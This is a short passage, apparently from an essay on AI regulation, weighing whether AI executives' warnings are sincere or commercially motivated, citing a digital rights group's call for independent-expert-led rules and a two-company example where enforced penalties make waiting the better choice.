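A company can fear its product, face pressure from rivals and also benefit from talking about the danger. Amodei could believe every word of his essays and still find it easiest to support rules that Anthropic already follows. Executives also differ, so evidence that one exaggerates is weak evidence that the others do.

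Even if executives are warning people for commercial reasons, the danger may still be real, so their motive matters less for policy than it might seem. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, takes this view in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, wants strict regulation that deals with the harm AI has already done and prevents more, without strengthening the largest companies. She wants lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities instead of executives.

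An enforced rule doesn't depend on the companies' sincerity either. In the two-company example, a penalty of 2 with reliable inspection makes waiting the better choice whether a company is truly frightened or only claims to be.
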